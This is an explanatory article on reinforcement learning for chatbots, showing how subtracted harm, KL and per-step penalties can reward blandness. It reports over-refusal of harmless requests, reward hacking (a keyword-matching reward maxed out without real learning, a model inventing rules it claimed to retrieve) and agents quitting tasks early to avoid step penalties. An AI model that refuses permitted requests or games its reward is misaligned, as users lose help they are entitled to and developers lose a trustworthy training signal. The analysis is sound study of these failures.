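# How penalties subtracted from a reward can pay a model for being unlike what is penalized

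## How a model is trained on a reward with penalties

Developers finish training most chatbots with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. Developers usually care about several things, so the rating often adds points for helpfulness and subtracts points for harm. A chatbot trained on such a rating can develop a behavior researchers call over-refusal, where it refuses questions that hardly anyone would call harmful, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

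Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran into an early version of it. Many of their chatbots gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They blamed too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. When a user is trying to provoke the model, "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and recognizing such prompts is easier to learn than being useful. A follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), traced the fault to the human raters, who had rewarded evasive replies. (The reward in the 2022 work came from one learned score covering both qualities, so there was no literal subtraction in it.)

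In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a helpfulness score minus a weight times a learned harm score, trying seven weights from 0.01 to 100. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Weights of 5 and above increased harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than a method that adjusts the weight during training. The researchers did not count refusals, so the lost helpfulness could have taken other forms, though they note that a refusal can count as safe.

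Over-refusal is still a frequent result of safety training, according to Kim and Kumar's *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). They mix harmless prompts into their own training to stop the model from collapsing into strict refusals, but that may not be enough. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning for safety raised the model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, both in relative terms, although the training set included harmless prompts and the judge scored both kinds. A later training stage moved both figures in the opposite direction. So over-refusal has more than one cause. One is that a harm score can keep falling after an answer is already fine, and the reward keeps rising as it falls.

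### The training loop

One round of training starts with a prompt, to which the model samples one or more answers. A reward function gives each answer a single number. The training program then subtracts a baseline, roughly what an answer to that prompt usually earns, and the remainder is the answer's advantage, A. Finally the program adjusts the model's parameters θ in the direction

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

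Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and the gradient ∇ points toward parameter settings that make y more likely. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a positive A makes the answer more likely and a negative A makes it less likely. The loop then repeats, often for thousands of batches of prompts or more.

An answer with a high reward is therefore not reinforced if the baseline is higher. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because the baseline rises by the same amount. Training responds to differences in reward between the answers the model actually produces.

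Older methods estimate the baseline with an extra network, itself a large language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) that does without one. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 per question in the original work, and compares each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

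This procedure, called group normalization, uses the mean as the baseline and divides by the standard deviation to put every prompt's advantages on a common scale. The division also has side effects on penalties, and these side effects matter most for answer length.

### Where the scores come from

A program can score a model's answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual method, which gives a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 if it isn't, then applies group normalization.

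No such check exists for whether a reply to an upset user was good, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If two answers score R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of about 73%. Training the reward model minimizes −log σ(R_preferred − R_rejected) over all the recorded choices.

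That formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no special meaning. A harm score learned only from comparisons can therefore rank one answer as less harmful than another, but it can't show whether either is harmless enough. Developers have to set that threshold some other way, for instance with separate safe/unsafe labels, as Dai and colleagues did.

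A reward model also learns the bias in the comparisons it is trained on. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained only on harmlessness data did best overall, except on tasks where a proper answer is preferable to a refusal, which are the tasks that matter for over-refusal. The same paper reports over 500 public reward models trained on HH-RLHF, the dataset from Bai and colleagues' work.

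Penalties often come from a classifier instead. A classifier outputs a probability p between 0 and 1 that a text belongs to some category, such as "harmful". Behind the probability sits an unbounded raw score, the logit:

logit = log(p / (1 − p))

Applying σ to the logit gives back p. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, a probability of 0.01 to about −4.6, and a probability of 0.001 to about −6.9. Going from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the probability by only 0.009 but lowers the logit by 2.3. An already harmless answer can therefore gain much more by becoming blander if the developer subtracts the logit rather than p.

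### One reward from several scores

Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so developers combine the scores. The simplest composite reward with a penalty is

R = T − λS

where T is the task score, S is the penalty score and λ is the penalty weight. The weight works as an exchange rate. At λ = 5, lowering S by 0.1 earns exactly as much as raising T by 0.5. With more objectives the sum just gets longer. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe adding up all the components and then applying group normalization to the total as the standard approach.

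In an invented example, a user asks which cleaning products should never be mixed, and the model samples four answers. T is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, S is a classifier's probability of harm, and λ is 5.

| Answer | T | S | R = T − 5S | Advantage | Advantage if λ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer, naming the gases | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.78 |
| B: short, correct list | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.8 | +1.4 | +0.47 |
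| C: refusal | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −1.72 |
| D: answer that dwells on how to produce the gas | 0.9 | 0.30 | −0.6 | −1.4 | +0.47 |

The four rewards average 0.1. Their distances from that average are −0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.7. Squaring these and averaging gives 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing each distance by 0.5 gives the advantages. (Some software divides by three instead of four when averaging the squares, which shrinks all the advantages a little and leaves their signs alone.)

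The penalty works as intended on answer D, which the helpfulness score alone would have reinforced. It also reverses the signs for the refusal and the full answer, so training now makes the refusal more likely and the full answer less likely. If the developers would have accepted any harm score below 0.25, the full answer was acceptable, but the penalty still took a whole point off its score and nothing off the refusal's. Answer B gains most, so this group mainly teaches the model to be brief. If the model had not sampled B, the refusal would have scored highest.

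Leaving out T altogether is worse. In one experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the reward was 1 if a safety classifier judged both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise, with no credit for being useful. Training on this reward raised the model's refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6% when it answered without a reasoning step. Most of those refusals were probably appropriate, since the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. But if the rate covers the whole set, there were at most about 75 prompts the model didn't refuse, so it must have refused at least 135 of the benign ones. The reward was the same for every response the classifier judged safe, so a harm score that keeps falling can't explain the increase. Refusing reliably earned the full reward.

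### The KL penalty

One penalty turns up in most RLHF regardless of what the task is. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers save a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, and during training they penalize the new model for drifting away from it. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

P is the trained model's distribution over outputs and Q is the reference model's. The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two are identical. If the reference model opens its replies with an apology half the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time, the divergence over that one choice is about 0.37. There are too many possible outputs to sum over, so training programs estimate the divergence from the sampled answers.

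The weight on the KL penalty is usually called β. When the penalty is part of the reward, the formula becomes R = T − β·KL, which has the same form as before. GRPO normally puts the KL term in the training objective instead of the reward, so the group normalization doesn't apply to it. Typical weights are small, such as 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in Kim and Kumar's experiments.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. Lambert lists what models produce when optimization goes too far, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. As of 2026, most RLHF uses some form of KL penalty. Training on automatically checked answers relies on it less, and many such setups omit it.

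### Why developers add penalties

The need for penalties comes from the task score's being a stand-in for what developers want. Reward hacking is what happens when optimizing an imperfect stand-in leads to poor results by the true standard. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea formal. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a way of behaving π earns under the stand-in, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

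J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ improves the measured score but makes the actual outcome worse. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer to have the other two rooms cleaned.

There are many cases of language models earning a high reward without properly learning the intended behavior. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes training a model to give safety labels with explanations that fit them. A reward based only on keyword matching rose close to its maximum of 1.0 within the first few training steps, but the explanations did not become properly consistent with the labels.

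When developers spot an exploit like this, the easy fix is to add another term to the reward. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains a model to look up safety rules before answering. In earlier tests, the model sometimes made up rules and wrote as though it had retrieved them, so the training reward includes a check that sets the entire reward to zero for such answers. The reward also includes scores for safety and for complying with sensitive but permissible requests, and a deduction of 0.4 for every faulty lookup request.

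Separate terms are also easier to maintain than one overall score. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give the example of human raters who, when ranking replies about self-harm, favored those with a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other regions. Correcting such a preference often means relabeling the comparison data or collecting more. Mu and colleagues had a language model answer narrow yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it was judgmental. They multiplied the probabilities of the answers by fitted weights and added them to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Tuning the questions took only 518 hand-labeled replies. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback, and it refused fewer safe prompts. *Reasoning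 as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also found that separate safety and helpfulness rewards, each applied to its own kind of prompt, balanced safety and refusals better than one preference score for all prompts.

So composite rewards can reduce over-refusal as well as cause it, depending largely on how their parts are combined. A task score with penalties attached is still a proxy, and Skalse and colleagues' definition applies to the sum as it did to the original score. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximizes that one whatever the weights, unless they differ greatly. Bai and colleagues expected harmlessness to be easier to learn than helpfulness, since a model can achieve most of it by flatly refusing.

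## Why subtracting a penalty also rewards distance

Training a chatbot on T − λS produces the same model as training it on T + λ(0.5 − S), because the two rewards differ only by the constant 0.5λ. A developer would probably describe the safety term in the first as a penalty for harm, and in the second as a bonus for keeping the harm score under 0.5.

### Why the sign makes no difference

With a general threshold τ in place of 0.5, multiplying out the bonus version gives

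T + λ(τ − S) = (T − λS) + λτ

The extra λτ is the same for every answer, so it cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared. In both versions, the gap between the rewards of answers a and b is (T_a − T_b) − λ(S_a − S_b). In the cleaning-products example, where λ was 5, a threshold of 0.5 adds 2.5 to each reward. The four rewards become 2.5, 3.3, 2.7 and 1.9, and their mean rises from 0.1 to 2.6. All four are now positive, including the reward for the answer that dwells on how to produce the gas, but training still makes that answer less likely because its advantage is still −1.4.

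The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that two reward functions have the same best model under a KL penalty when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves the same for a wider family of drift penalties.

The argument requires the reward to reach the training step undistorted. If the training program clipped negative rewards to zero, the full answer (0.0) and the gas-making answer (−0.6) would end up with the same reward. Adding 2.5 to both before clipping would keep their rewards different. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) notes more generally that any non-linear transformation of a reward is sensitive to such constants. The argument also assumes that each answer receives the constant exactly once, which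 is not true when a model takes many scored steps and decides when to stop.

### The dissimilarity bonus

Now let τ be a real threshold, so that the developers would accept any answer with S at or below it and want no further reduction. With the same task score, an answer below the threshold earns λ(τ − S) more than an answer exactly at the threshold. That extra amount is the dissimilarity bonus. Splitting up the ordinary penalty shows where it sits:

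−λS = −λτ + λ·max(0, τ − S) − λ·max(0, S − τ)

The constant −λτ doesn't change which answers the reward favors. The term with max(0, τ − S) is the dissimilarity bonus, which is zero for unacceptable answers. The term with max(0, S − τ) is a hinge penalty, which is zero for acceptable ones. A developer who wanted only the hinge penalty but subtracted λS because it was simpler has also added the bonus.

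A term contains this bonus only if it scores some acceptable answers higher than others, whether it is written as a reward or a penalty. For example, giving one point to every answer with S ≤ τ differs only by a constant from taking one point from every answer with S > τ. Neither version contains the bonus, because both score all acceptable answers equally.

The definition depends heavily on τ. Developers who want as little toxicity as possible have a threshold of zero, and for them −λS contains no bonus because it rewards only what they asked for. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same penalty contains a bonus simply because they would set τ differently.

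The bonus can't exceed λτ if S is a probability, but it has no upper limit if S is a logit. Wang and colleagues give an example with reward-model scores, which behave like logits. They call an answer good on some property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while a second has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. The first answer's log-odds are 2.2 and 2.2, and the second's are −0.2 and 4.6. Both pairs sum to 4.4, so adding the raw scores gives both answers the same reward, although the second is more likely than not to be unhelpful.

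Making the penalty flat below τ deliberately ignores differences between scores in that range. Skalse and colleagues call one reward a simplification of another if it turns some preferences into ties but never reverses a preference or breaks a tie. A hinge penalty is a simplification of the linear one when single answers are compared, but not when the comparison includes ways of answering that involve chance, which is how language models normally answer. Suppose one model's answers always have S = 0.4, while another's have S = 0 half the time and S = 0.6 the other half. At τ = 0.5, the hinge penalty favors the first model, since none of its answers is over the threshold. The linear penalty favors the second, because its very bland answers offset the bad ones and bring its average down to 0.3, even though half its answers are unacceptable.

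Skalse and colleagues also prove that, across all the ways of behaving that involve chance, two rewards that are not constant must either rank every behavior identically or conflict in this way somewhere. Removing the dissimilarity bonus therefore changes which models a reward favors, and a developer has to decide that the new ranking is better.

### Three answers under two penalties

Suppose a model can give three answers to a sensitive but legitimate question, and τ is 0.5. The table shows each answer's reward under a linear penalty, T − λS, and a hinge penalty, T − λ·max(0, S − 0.5), for three values of λ. All the numbers are invented.

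| Answer | T | S | Linear, λ = 0.1 | Linear, λ = 1 | Linear, λ = 6 | Hinge, λ = 0.1 | Hinge, λ = 1 | Hinge, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Refusal | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Harmful answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.20 | −3.30 | 0.88 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

Under the linear penalty, the good answer scores higher than the harmful one when 0.8 − 0.1λ > 0.9 − 0.7λ, or λ > 0.17, and higher than the refusal when 0.8 − 0.1λ > 0.3, or λ < 5. At λ = 6, the good answer gets a dissimilarity bonus of 2.4 and the refusal gets 3.0. This difference of 0.6 exceeds the good answer's 0.5 lead in helpfulness, so the refusal scores higher. Under the hinge penalty, neither the good answer nor the refusal is penalized, and the good answer scores highest for every λ above 0.5.

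In general, a less helpful answer overtakes a more helpful one under the linear penalty once λ exceeds the gap in T divided by the gap in S. Helpful answers on sensitive subjects are therefore the easiest to overtake, since even acceptable ones tend to have higher harm scores. If the good answer had a harm score of 0.3, still well below the threshold, the refusal would overtake it at λ = 1.7 instead of 5.

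Sometimes no weight λ makes the good answer score highest. Suppose the good answer has T = 0.5 and S = 0.35, the refusal has T = 0.1 and S = 0, and the harmful answer has T = 0.9 and S = 0.55. The good answer beats the harmful one only if λ > 2 and beats the refusal only if λ < 1.14, so tuning λ can't help. With a hinge penalty, any λ above 8 works.

The hinge penalty needs a weight as large as 8 because it counts only the excess over the threshold, here 0.05, which is small when an answer is slightly over. If the harmful answer in the table had S = 0.51, the hinge penalty would need λ > 10 to rank the good answer first, while the linear penalty would need only 0.24. To avoid this, developers can subtract a flat amount from the reward as soon as an answer crosses the threshold.

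Training can also reinforce an answer that doesn't have the highest reward. At λ = 4, the linear penalty gives rewards of 0.4 for the good answer, 0.3 for the refusal and −1.9 for the harmful answer. If the model samples one of each, group normalization gives advantages of 0.75, 0.66 and −1.41, so training reinforces the refusal almost as strongly as the good answer. Under the hinge penalty at the same weight, the advantages are 1.36, −0.34 and −1.02, so training makes the refusal less likely. The problem with the linear penalty can correct itself once the model stops producing harmful answers, because the groups then contain only good answers and refusals, and the refusals score below average. But by then the model may refuse far more often than it did at the start.

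### How the bonus changes probabilities

Training rarely hands all the probability to the top-scoring answer, partly because of the KL penalty. The best possible model under a reward R and a KL penalty with weight β has an exact formula. The objective is to maximize

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over answers the model π gives to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model. Define a new distribution by taking each answer's probability under the reference model and multiplying it by exp(R/β):

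π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = β(log π* − log π_ref + log Z). Substituting this for R in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π*. Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

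With a linear penalty, π* is proportional to π_ref·exp((T − λS)/β). For two answers a and b, the ratio of probabilities is

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((T_a − T_b − λ(S_a − S_b))/β)

Now suppose both answers are acceptable and equally helpful, but one has a harm score of 0.2 and the other, blander one has a score of 0.1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.05 (a value of β that Lambert gives for one current open-source training program), training multiplies the odds of the blander answer over the other by e^(0.1/0.05) = e², or about 7.4. If the reference model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would give the blander one 88% of the time. A hinge penalty would leave them at 50% each.

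The same arithmetic applies to the table above at λ = 6, where the refusal scores 0.1 higher than the good answer. If the reference model refused once per fifty good answers, the tilted model would refuse about once per seven good answers.

These figures assume perfect optimization, which actual training doesn't reach. Group normalization also rescales the rewards, which changes the exponent. But the shift is still in the same direction, and a smaller β makes it larger. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues similarly that when rewards have only two values and β is small enough, any advantage in how often the outputs are valid outweighs closeness to the original model. It adds that a language model can easily put nearly all its probability on one valid output, since it only has to learn which token comes next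 at each position. A stock refusal would be an easy output to concentrate on in this way.

Wang and colleagues show how little the extra distance may matter. They compare two answers, one with a 99% chance of being preferred to a good reference answer and one with a 99.9% chance. With raw reward-model scores and a KL weight of 1, the tilt multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten. Yet a person would find little difference between them, and the reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) raises the same concern about combining different people's preferences into one reward, where errors that look minor can become large once training optimizes that reward.

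### Noisy scores and safety margins

So far we have assumed a sharp threshold, which lets the model stay right beside it without being penalized. In practice, classifiers make errors. The model also doesn't control S exactly, because it learns a way of answering and the answers it produces that way vary. Both kinds of variation make a penalty more likely near the threshold than farther away, so some of the bonus for distance returns.

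Suppose the measured score is the intended score S plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reward subtracts a flat 10 whenever the measured score is above 0.5. The expected penalty is then 10 times the probability that the measured score is above 0.5. The last column of the table uses a hinge penalty of weight 10 instead of the flat penalty.

| Intended S | Chance of measuring above 0.5 | Expected flat penalty | Expected hinge penalty |
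|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

Under the flat penalty, moving from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the reward by about 1.4 points, although both scores are acceptable. Helpfulness runs only from 0 to 1 in these examples, so a useless answer at 0.3 would get a higher reward than a perfect answer at 0.4. A threshold alone therefore doesn't guarantee a flat reward. Under the hinge penalty, the same move raises the reward by only about 0.07, because that penalty subtracts almost nothing for a small overshoot.

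There is a good case for rewarding distance. If a 10-point penalty accurately reflects the damage an unacceptable answer does, a model that keeps its distance from such answers leaves a margin for error, as a careful person would with an unreliable gauge. Cutting the chance of a serious error from 16% to 2.3% may well justify a blander answer.

This kind of margin also has a sensible size. Suppose an answer gains 0.1 in helpfulness for every 0.1 it gains in S. With the flat penalty of 10, the best intended score is about 0.23, and raising the penalty to 100 lowers it only to about 0.15. A linear penalty can't produce a moderate margin here. The model does best by lowering S to 0 if λ is above 1, and by raising S as far as it can, past the threshold, if λ is below 1.

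A margin for error becomes less valuable as the score falls further below the threshold. Lowering the score from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the expected flat penalty by about 0.01, but it reduces a linear penalty with λ = 5 by 0.5. Noise can justify rewarding distance near the threshold, but not rewarding it equally at every distance.

The case for a margin also depends on the kind of errors the classifier makes. If the errors are random, they average out, and moving away from the line makes harm less likely. But a classifier may raise its score whenever an answer mentions ammonia, whatever the answer says about it. The model can then lower S by leaving out the word, or by not answering, without making anyone safer. The penalty would still reward this, and the user would lose the warning about ammonia.

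### When the model decides how long to continue

The constant-shift argument assumed one score per answer. Many tasks give a reward at every step, and the reward for the whole attempt, or episode, is the sum. Adding c to each step's reward therefore adds c times the number of steps to the episode's reward. If the model can choose the number of steps, the total added is no longer the same for every option.

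*Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) explains that if a large enough constant is subtracted from every reward, the best behavior is to end the episode as quickly as possible, while adding a large enough constant makes it best to keep the episode going. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks built on this effect. In both, an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The only difference is that every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should stay as long as it can in the first and leave at once in the second.

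The sign of a reward does matter when an agent can stop, because stopping earns zero and the reward for each further step is measured against that. A model that must give one answer and receives one score for it has no such zero-reward alternative.

The problem became well known in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In a common method, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent gets a higher reward for steps that look more like the expert's. Two popular reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, so they rank individual steps in the same order.

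*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows how differently the formulas can behave. In its smallest example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. An agent could instead go from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The discriminator gives the backward step almost no reward, since the expert never took it. But with the positive formula, the agent is rewarded again for repeating the forward step, so the detour earns more than the expert's route. Using the paper's values and discounting rewards by 1% per step, the detour earns about 1.06 and the expert's route about 0.77.

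They also trained an agent with a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave D = 0.5 at every step, so the reward was a positive constant. The task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward and the episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score. The reward was the same for good and bad movements, but the agent could collect it for longer by staying upright.

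In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) studied the opposite problem, which they call termination bias. An agent that earns a negative reward at every step tends to end the episode as soon as it can. If the only way to end it is to reach the goal, this looks like success. In their simpler tasks, agents learned to reach the goal even with a discriminator that had learned nothing. So they also used tasks in which the episode could end without success. In one, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red door was still closed. In another, touching lava ended the episode. Agents trained with the negative formula settled on poor behavior in such tasks.

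Researchers disagree about how to fix this. Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator learn a value for the state after the episode ends, instead of automatically setting it to zero. Jena and colleagues found that this also did poorly in tasks with several ways to finish, since the agent might not distinguish a good ending from a bad one. They preferred log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, and it did better in those tasks. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that this formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's clumsy steps, so agents learn to finish early.

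Language models can have the same problem. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that an episode ends when the model produces a marker that closes its answer, so its length depends on the model's behavior. This doesn't affect a chatbot that receives one safety score for a finished answer, but the problem can arise when a penalty is subtracted for every token or action. For example, suppose an agent takes 30 steps per task, solves 60% of its tasks, gets 1 point for each success and loses 0.05 points per step. Trying a task yields 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9 points on average, while quitting after one step loses only 0.05. Trying would score better than quitting only if the penalty were below about 0.02 points per step.

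*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this incentive in a controller that directs another model's reasoning within a budget. If the only penalty were for going over budget, the controller could avoid it by stopping on unsolved questions. The researchers therefore also penalized stopping on a wrong answer with budget left over. They didn't penalize deviations within 10% of the budget.

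In an example from image generation, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to inspect its own picture and either revise it or declare it done. Their standard reward subtracted 0.5 for declaring a wrong picture done and added nothing for declaring a correct one done, so stopping broke even only at complete confidence. In a comparison run, they added a bonus for stopping on a correct picture and a penalty of 0.5 for editing one, which lowered the break-even confidence to 0.5. The model began to stop too early, and accuracy fell from 82 to 79. Of its 116 final failures, 112 were wrong pictures it had declared done.

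### Step rewards that don't change the best behavior

There is a way to add rewards at every step without changing which behavior is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each step from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, at most 1, is the factor by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. An agent that moves to a higher potential gains, and an agent that moves back loses what it gained. Going round in circles therefore earns nothing.

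The proof is a matter of cancellation. With γ = 1 and three steps, the additions are (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂), and everything disappears except Φ₃ − Φ₀. In Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, the general result for an episode of N steps is

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting point, but it may be able to influence Φ(s_N) by choosing where the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards for entering them are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the agent prefers the end state with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this, because it cancels any potential the agent has gained along the way.

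De Asis and colleagues apply this to constant penalties. Subtracting b from the reward at every step becomes potential-based shaping if the penalty on the last step is b/(1 − γ) instead of b. With b = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the final penalty is 5. This equals the total discounted penalty for continuing forever, so an agent can no longer reduce its penalty by quitting early. It also has no reason to hurry, because the corrected penalty doesn't affect which behavior is best. A developer who wants a step penalty to make a model faster has to accept that it also gives the model some incentive to give up.

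Shaping can still change how quickly a model learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that a simple shift of the potential can make shaping more effective without altering the preferences it encodes. De Asis and colleagues found that subtracting a running average, with their correction for endings, can speed up learning.

*From r to Q* (2024) extends the result to rewards for individual tokens in language models. Two such rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping have the same best model and predict the same human preferences, provided the compared answers start from the same point and run to the end.

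Developers can also score harm during an answer and not just at the end. If the reward subtracts λS after every token, the penalties add up, and the model can reduce the total by stopping early. If it instead rewards each token for how much it lowers S, the intermediate scores cancel and leave λ(S₀ − S_N), where S₀ is the score before the answer begins and S_N is the score of the finished answer. Since S₀ is the same for every answer to a prompt, this has the same effect as the ordinary linear penalty, including the bonus for dissimilarity. Setting the final potential, −λS_N, to zero would remove both the bonus and the penalty. Ng and colleagues proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best behavior unchanged without further assumptions about the task. A penalty is useful only if it changes the best behavior, so it can't have that guarantee.

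## Penalties built from similarity or toxicity scores

The answer with the lowest penalty score gets the largest dissimilarity bonus. Which answer that is depends on how the developer measures closeness to the penalized concept. Four measures are common, and three of them have no lower limit.

| Score | Formula | Range | What may lie at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between embeddings | u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) | −1 to 1 | Blank or off-topic pictures and text |
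| Projection on a concept direction | h·d | No limit | Whatever the model represents as the concept's opposite |
| Classifier logit | log(p / (1 − p)) | No limit | Bland text without any word the classifier links to the concept |
| Log-likelihood under a model of unwanted text | Σ log P(token) | 0 or below, no lower limit | Garbled or very long text |

### Four ways of being far away

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or a picture. CLIP, a widely used network, has one encoder for pictures and one for text. Its training pulls the embeddings of a picture and its caption toward the same direction and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes the usual reward based on these embeddings, which is the cosine of the angle between the embedding of the camera image and that of a sentence describing the goal. To penalize an unwanted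 scene, a developer subtracts the image's similarity to a sentence describing that scene. With a weight of λ, this penalty can vary by at most 2λ. But a photograph of a ceiling is probably even less similar to a sentence about a car crash than a picture of a safe road is, so it would receive a smaller penalty.

A concept direction d is a list of numbers computed from a language model's internal activity. Researchers average that activity over sentences that express the concept, then subtract its average over matched sentences that don't. The score of a new text is h·d, where h is the model's internal activity on that text. This score depends on the length of h as well as its angle to d, so it has no fixed limits. A very negative score means that h points strongly toward the contrasting sentences, which the developers may not have wanted more of.

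A classifier's toxicity probabilities of 1% and 0.01% differ by only 0.0099, but their logits differ by 4.6, about as much as the logits of 50% and 1%. So a penalty on the logit rewards a model about as much for lowering the probability from 1% to 0.01% as for lowering it from 50% to 1%. The drop from 1% to 0.01% may not even mean politer text. Scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, measure how probable it is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (discussed below) point out.

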